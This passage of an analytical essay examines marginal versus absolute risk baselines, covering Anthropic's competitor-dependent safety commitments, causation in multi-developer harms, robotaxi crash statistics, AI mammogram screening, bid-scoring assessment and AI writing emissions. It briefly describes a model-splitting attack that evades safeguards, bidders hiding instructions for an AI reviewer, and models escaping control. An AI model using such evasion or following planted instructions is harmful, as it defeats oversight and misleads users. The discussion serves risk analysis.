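Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others went ahead, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The baseline in this argument is a world in which Anthropic has fallen behind. Nobody can observe that world, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to find it alarming.

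Anthropic describes its old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. That isn't quite right, given the clause about competitors. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, more accurately notes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

The new policy contains promises that depend on competitors, and these call for stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts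 a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying development or deployment.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, the situation Williams and colleagues worry about. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

It isn't clear whether the promises to delay apply yet. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, either by replacing the company's researchers or by being part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos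 5.2, probably hadn't crossed it.

The acceleration test also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, and defines the rate so that going from a ninefold improvement each year to an 81-fold one counts as double. In July it decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely prevented a slowdown, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. Suppose that progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. The rate is then double what it would have been without AI tools, but the same as in the past. Anthropic's aim is reasonable, but the choice of baseline can decide close cases. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which is just short of a doubling.

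### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It separates security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, such as filters and refusals.

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, even if another developer released it. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when they could download a better one.

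Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may justify weaker safety measures in the same way. There are good reasons not to allow it. Filters and refusals also protect ordinary users from bad medical advice or encouragement to harm themselves, and a better open-weight model elsewhere doesn't protect those users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the Code also requires companies to set criteria for accepting a risk and to include a safety margin. A company that relied on a rival's low standards would have to explain how those standards fit its own criteria.

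### When weaker safeguards would add no risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their clauses by arguing that matching a careless rival would add little to total risk. To know whether that is true, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if the company weakened its own.

Each judgment is difficult. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it knows less about other companies' models. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret. Both would lead a company to overestimate the danger of a rival's model, and so to weaken its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

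Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with something dangerous, and an obscure open-weight model would give it. Thirty of them know about the model and can run it. The other 70 use only a popular chatbot, which refuses. If the chatbot's maker drops its filters to match the open model, the number who get help rises from 30 to 100, even though the open model already offered the same help. People can often switch models easily, but running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill that using a chatbot doesn't.

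Williams and colleagues think the condition about combining models is the least likely to hold. They cite Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, who showed in 2024 how an attacker can split a task between two models. A weak model with few safeguards handles the obviously malicious parts, and a strong model with good safeguards solves difficult parts that look innocent. In one of their tests, the pair produced code with a deliberate security hole 43% of the time, while neither model alone did so more than 3% of the time. A company that compares its model with each rival separately would miss this risk.

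The argument fails for harms that come from ordinary use. Say a careless company has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 10 in every million each year, or 100 people. A more careful company has 100 million users and harms 1 in every million, which is also 100 people. If the careful company adopts its rival's standards, it will harm 1,000 people a year instead. The total will rise from 200 to 1,100, and the rival's bad record does not offset any of that increase.

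Risks from AI systems acting on their own add up too. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two independent models like it escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

Sometimes the conditions will hold, and an attacker turned away by one company would get the same help from another. Each company can then truthfully say that its own safeguards make no difference. Each operator of the five asbestos mines can likewise say that its mine made no difference, because any two were enough to make the worker ill. But if we accept this argument from all five, we must conclude that none of them made him ill.

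The argument relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which someone causes a harm only if it would not have happened without their action. Courts have long made exceptions. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railroad's engine started a fire that may have merged with other fires before it burned a man's property. The court held that the railroad was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fires might have done the same damage alone.

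The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first and second mines together are sufficient, but the second alone is not, so the first mine is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other four.

Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face liability on similar grounds if several models contributed to one person's injury, for example by helping a stalker make fake sexual images of her. A company that had a safeguard against this and dropped it to match a rival would have an especially weak defense, because it could hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable.

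Wright's test shows who contributed to a harm but not how much. Some critics of marginal risk have proposed a rough estimate that divides the total risk among the three to ten leading AI developers, giving each between a tenth and a third. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

In an online debate about this argument, another participant answered with a deliberately simple model in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later disasters, and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe.

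| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of the total rather than a third. The participant who proposed the model called the scenario terrible and didn't offer it as an excuse. They argued that most of the danger comes with the first developer, so dividing the total by the number of companies overstates how much one more adds. They agreed that the calculation leaves out any chance of an agreement to stop, and that each additional company makes such an agreement harder to keep.

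The critic conceded that the rough calculation fails when risks are this large but said, correctly, that it works better for small ones. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of it. The critic also argued that at an 80% risk of extinction, hardly anyone should want to be even the first developer. The companies would then have no reason to cheat on an agreement to stop, and would only need to be confident that the others were stopping too.

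A further difficulty is that the three developers are identical, so each can claim to be the third and to add only 2.88 points of risk. Their claims add up to 8.64 points out of 89.28, which leaves more than 80 points that no developer accepts responsibility for. A developer deciding alone whether to quit can reasonably use 2.88, but a government deciding whether to stop all three should use 89.28.

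Defenders of companies like Anthropic reply that these developers justify their work on the grounds that it reduces risk, not that it adds little. In the model, if the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe while the other two keep their 10%, total risk falls to about 76%, which is 10 points lower than if the third developer had stayed out. The third developer reduces total risk only if its chance is above about 19%, so it has to be about twice as careful as its rivals, not just somewhat more careful. Each developer has to estimate its own chance, and most probably think well of their own safety work.

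### Fixed dates and absolute risk

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, reveal more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

A baseline with a fixed date does not drift as other companies release dangerous models. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

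But a baseline fixed at a past date becomes less informative with time. Trials can only imitate the conditions of 2023, as developers who test models against an internet-only control have found. And once many models are well past the threshold, comparing them with 2023 makes them all look dangerous without showing which would make things worse. If risk was 100 on some scale in 2023, is 160 with today's models and would be 165 with a new one, the new model raises risk by 3% from today's level and brings the total to 65% above the 2023 level. A developer should be expected to inform only one decision if it publishes only one figure, since the 3% can help a company decide whether withholding the model would protect anyone, and the 65% can help a government decide whether the whole industry needs to slow down.

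Anthropic has taken steps toward reporting both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to that from models already released. Every three to six months, it must publish a report assessing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it believes the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must explain what it knows about them, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

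These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without anyone noticing, but they don't set a level of absolute risk at which the company must stop.

Older industries set acceptable levels of absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard, which limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead, because absolute risk is so hard to estimate.

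Even rough estimates of absolute risk would let a government limit the total risk from all developers. If it decided to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, it could give five developers an allowance of 1 in 50,000 each, and a sixth could enter only if the others gave up part of theirs. No company could then gain by pointing to a careless rival, because the rival's risk would count toward the same total. But somebody would have to check the estimates and take allowances away from companies that exceeded them, and no developer can do that to its competitors.

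## Replacing human work: drivers, radiologists and writers

Police record many car crashes, so the risk of driving can be estimated, but nobody can measure the absolute risk of an AI catastrophe. Driving also has a clearer baseline than companionship or play. A driverless taxi replaces a driver, whereas it is often uncertain whether a chatbot or toy replaces a therapist or caregiver. An assessor still has to decide which humans to compare the software with, and claims that AI outperforms people are often vague about which people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and found that they lacked rigor and documentation.

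### Counting crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

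The figure for Waymo's cars comes from crash reports that federal rules require. For the human figure, Waymo's analysts start with police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways, where the cars have driven little, and give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, since the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the local human rate but only 66% below the Phoenix rate.

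The analysts also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that divides its own cars' crashes by their mileage gets the second rate. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi company's rate with the first figure can make the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

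The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo's analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate that may not hold in its cities. It does not make this correction for serious injuries.

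Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by insurers, removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They read accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. When only such crashes are counted, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction that Waymo reports.

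The two analyses agree less about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest presumably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's analysts gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive. The reduction is 76% with Teoh and colleagues' baseline and 90% with Waymo's. Waymo's baseline is better if its taxis mostly replace driving on those streets.

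Even a definition of a serious crash that sounds objective, such as any crash in which a car is towed, can make self-driving cars look worse than they are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents involving self-driving cars from all companies. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 of them, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage alone can't explain the difference, because other drivers usually ran into the self-driving cars. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if a human could have driven it home.

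Empty cars bias the comparison in favor of driverless cars because they have nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. In Jang's data, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that the cars do crash less.

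Robotaxis could still increase the total number of crashes if they add enough traffic. Waymo says this would require an increase of more than 80% in overall driving, but the threshold depends on what its rides replace. At its reported rates, a million robotaxi miles add 0.67 injury crashes, and removing a million miles of human driving prevents 3.77. Waymo therefore reduces injury crashes as long as each mile its cars drive, with or without passengers, removes at least 0.18 miles of human driving on average. That seems likely where most passengers would otherwise have gone by car, but rides that replace walking or taking the bus remove no human driving.

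### Which human driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between comparing robotaxis with how people actually drive and comparing them with how well a person could drive, and they consider both comparisons legitimate. Waymo uses the average because it wants to measure the change from the status quo.

The average may still be wrong for particular passengers. Someone who would have called a human-driven taxi would probably have had a sober driver, but Waymo says there are no public data on how often such drivers crash. A man leaving a bar might otherwise have driven himself home drunk, so for him the robotaxi is probably a bigger improvement than average.

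| Human baseline | Measure | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same areas | Injury crashes per mile | 82% lower |
| All drivers, from insurance records | Injury claims per mile | 92% lower |
| Drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021 | Injury claims per mile | 90% lower |
| Simulated sober, attentive driver | Collisions avoided in 16 simulated conflicts | 12, against 10 for the simulated human |

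The insurance figures come from *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles*, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million driverless miles. The two percentages imply that drivers of newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims per mile than drivers in general. Part of the difference may be due to automatic braking and other driver assistance, which newer cars often have, but people who buy new cars may also be more careful. The lower baseline barely changes Waymo's percentage reduction because Waymo's own rate is so low.

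In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how Waymo's software would have responded when another road user did something dangerous. They ran the same conflicts with a model of an idealized human driver who is never impaired and always watching the threat. Waymo's software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the human model by 84%.

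This is a far stricter test than a comparison with the average driver, but it is small, and Waymo's own researchers ran it. The simulated human began each conflict from the position that Waymo's software had driven into. If the software had approached a junction too fast, the human model would have started at the same speed. The test therefore measures how well each reacts to danger, but not how well each avoids getting into it.

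### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human watches and takes over when necessary. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla's finance chief reportedly said that a car using the system was "10x safer" than a human-driven one.

Heise's *Tesla FSD* summarizes a Reuters investigation of such claims. Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with federal figures that include many milder crashes. Counting only airbag crashes on both sides reduced Tesla's advantage from 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the age of the cars, which averages 4.1 years for Tesla's fleet and 12.8 for the country. The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's November 2025 report "marketing puffery". Electrek reports that he compared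 the claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters also found the statistics misleading.

Tesla also compares the system with manually driven Teslas, which it considers the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This controls for the age of the cars. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they probably do so more on easy roads. They also take over when it gets into trouble, so the result measures how safe the human and computer are together, not how safe the computer would be alone.

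Tesla's robotaxis in Austin allow a more direct comparison, but the result still depends on the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that they had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an ordinary driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 over that distance, so the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. A federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles would give human drivers 1.6 crashes, making the robotaxis' rate more than eight times as high.

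The second ratio probably mistakenly compares crashes with crashed vehicles, since one crash every 500,000 miles is close to the national figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.6 crashed vehicles over the same distance, and the robotaxis' rate would be a little over five times as high. All three ratios may still be too high, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most drivers would not.

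### Slightly better than average

In 2017, before anyone had crash results like Waymo's, people were arguing over whether to allow self-driving cars that were only a little safer than humans. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued for allowing them. They modeled American road deaths under policies that allowed the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly every scenario. In some, waiting for nearly perfect cars led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

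The argument depends on counting people killed by human drivers while regulators wait as victims of the decision to delay. The model also includes the assumption that self-driving cars improve with experience, so deploying them earlier makes them improve sooner. Highway safety officials still make a similar complaint. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes the association's head as saying that people expect these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands.

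One reply is that nobody can tell in advance whether a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far, and the company says it still can't draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

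A bad crash can also set the technology back. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and one a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. Early deployment could cause more deaths than waiting if it leads to a ban that lasts for years. The benefit of deploying early also depends on how much safer human driving would have become in the meantime, for example through automatic braking or lower speed limits.

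A comparison with the average driver also hides who would benefit. If drunk or distracted people drive one mile in twenty, at ten times a careful driver's risk of crashing, the average risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times a careful driver's. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average has about 1.3 times a careful driver's risk. Drunk or distracted drivers who switched to it would be much safer, but careful drivers who switched would be about 30% more likely to crash.

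British law would probably not accept such a car. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety must be better with them than "it would otherwise be". The first phrase echoes Britain's careless driving law, which makes it an offense to drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Parliament therefore set two baselines, the standard of driving that other road users are entitled to and what would happen without the cars. RAND's slightly better car could meet the second but not the first.

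No police database records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Regulators may have to rely on simulated drivers instead. Waymo (2026) describes one that it developed with the Delft University of Technology to represent a careful, competent human. Unlike many older models, it can slow down in anticipation of a danger as well as react to one. But someone has to decide how careful the simulated driver should be, and a company has an interest in not setting the standard too high. Waymo has released the research code for noncommercial use, so outsiders can at least check what it chose.

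### A second pair of eyes

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers therefore knew what AI would replace and could randomly assign women to the old practice or the new one. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists still read the mammograms with the highest risk rating, but only one read the rest. In interim results, this cut the number of readings by 44%.

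Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, without causing more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's main aim, which was to check that AI didn't make such cancers noticeably more common.

The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if it came to light before the next screening. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and 82 more appeared afterward (338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%). Without AI, screening found 262 and 93 more appeared afterward (262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%). AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings.

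Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so radiologists and patients probably missed about 65 cancers in the group without AI. Many of these will presumably turn up at the next screening, in which case AI found similar cancers earlier and may have made them easier to treat. But some might never have made anyone ill, and finding those leads to needless treatment, even though it raises the detection rate just as much.

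The result also applies to a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American clinic would need to compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone. The trial did not test AI without radiologists, since at least one read every mammogram.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Doctors eventually find out about many of the cancers they missed, but an official who awards a contract never learns how the losing bidder would have performed. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, proposes a way to assess AI in cases like the contract award. It uses three kinds of evidence to estimate a new process's marginal risk relative to the old one, without knowing which decisions were correct.

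The first dimension is predictability, such as whether a system gives an application the same score after someone rewords it. Capability covers the underlying model's test results, its speed and its agreement with human reviewers. "Interaction dominance" compares how the systems perform against each other in games, such as trying to persuade each other. One system counts as better overall only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither system qualifies, the assessor must call them incomparable and say what further test might show which is better.

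Chen and colleagues applied part of the method to an organization in which two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than, say, one point, a third person reviews it. The organization was considering replacing one of the first two reviewers with a language model. The AI's scores were fairly consistent, but it agreed with a human less often than two humans agreed with each other. Using the AI also changed how often a third reviewer was needed, and there were early signs that it might favor large vendors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, uses an AI system for evaluating government tenders as its case.

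The comparison assumes that two human reviewers are good enough. Chen and colleagues state this assumption openly and admit that people often accept an existing process only because it hasn't yet failed badly or because nobody has a better one. Lee and colleagues also note that many of the human systems used as baselines never received formal certification.

Agreement with the old process proves very little if that process is poor. For example, two reviewers of 100 bids might share a prejudice against small firms and wrongly reject the same 20 good bids. If they judged the other 80 correctly, they would agree with each other on all 100. An AI that judged every bid correctly would agree with them on only 80 and so look riskier than they do, while an AI that had learned their prejudice would agree on all 100. The lower agreement that Chen and colleagues found could therefore mean that the AI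 was either worse or better than the humans.

Their method also allows assessors to adjust an AI's scores to match the distribution of human scores. This makes sense if the AI simply gives higher scores than humans do. But it can also erase a difference that the AI had scored correctly, and some of the agreement measured afterward will come from the adjustment.

High agreement does show that switching to AI would change few decisions. That may be all an organization wants to know if it has good reasons to trust its current decisions, but agreement with the AI can't supply those reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive expert checks for important cases in which human and AI disagree. This would catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but it would miss those affecting the 20 small firms in the example, which both make. To catch these, experts would also need to review a random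 sample of the bids on which human and AI agreed. A cheaper test would be to submit the same bid under the names of a large firm and a small one, and see whether the score changes.

Agreement on past bids can't reveal new kinds of failure either. The method assumes that AI brings no new risks large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, but Chen and colleagues also list the risk that a bidder could hide instructions to the AI in its application. Nobody had a reason to try this when only people read the applications.

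### What stops when a writer stops

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (2024), Bill Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer does.

The estimate for a human writer starts with a person's total yearly emissions. For an American, these are about 15 metric tons, or 1.7 kilograms for every hour of the day and night. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which they took from Mark Twain, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1.4 kilograms. For someone in India, whose yearly emissions are much lower, the page accounts for about 180 grams. The AI's page accounts for roughly one gram, including a share of the emissions from training the model.

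The writer's 15 tons include her heating, flights and food. Those emissions continue when an AI writes the page instead of her, so the calculation is wrong to count 1.4 kilograms as saved.

Dividing a writer's yearly footprint among her pages can be defended as bookkeeping, since accountants often divide a yearly total among that year's activities. But a page's share doesn't measure how much emissions would fall if she stopped writing.

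Tomlinson and colleagues have a better defense in their point that the human's computer alone emits more than the AI. They estimate that a laptop emits about 27 grams over the 50 minutes and a desktop computer 72. Those emissions can stop if AI does the writing. Counting only the laptop's emissions, AI's advantage falls from as much as 1,500 times to around 20 or 30, and the saving is about 26 grams a page, which an ordinary American car emits in roughly 100 meters.

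Even this saving depends on what the writer does next. If she spends the 50 minutes using the laptop for something else, the laptop keeps producing emissions, and the total rises by the AI's one gram. If she drives ten miles to see a friend, the total rises by about four kilograms, though she may enjoy the afternoon much more.

Whether AI writing reduces emissions also depends on whether a person would otherwise have written the page. Because AI text is cheap, people generate a lot of it that nobody would have paid a writer to produce. If the AI emits 1 gram a page and each human page it replaces saves 27 grams, it reduces emissions only when more than one in 27 of its pages replaces a human one. Shaolei Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem later in 2024, in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They estimated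 that American workers had 40 to 150 times the environmental impact of a typical language model for the same output, but warned that AI might lead to a new mixture of human and AI work instead of simply replacing people.

An assessor should therefore subtract only what stops because of the product. If a publisher closes an office after switching to AI, the assessor can subtract the emissions from heating it. If a writer loses her job and can no longer afford to fly, the assessor can subtract the emissions from her flights, but should also add the harm of losing her job. The publisher may also spend the money it saved on flights of its own, and those emissions would need to be added too.

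The same rule limits what companies can claim in the other two occupations. A Swedish hospital that needs 44% fewer mammogram readings saves on radiologists' salaries only if it employs fewer radiologists. If they read other scans instead, the benefit comes from those extra readings. Similarly, when an empty robotaxi crashes, the taxi driver it replaced avoids that crash, but she may still be at risk on the road if she now drives a delivery van.
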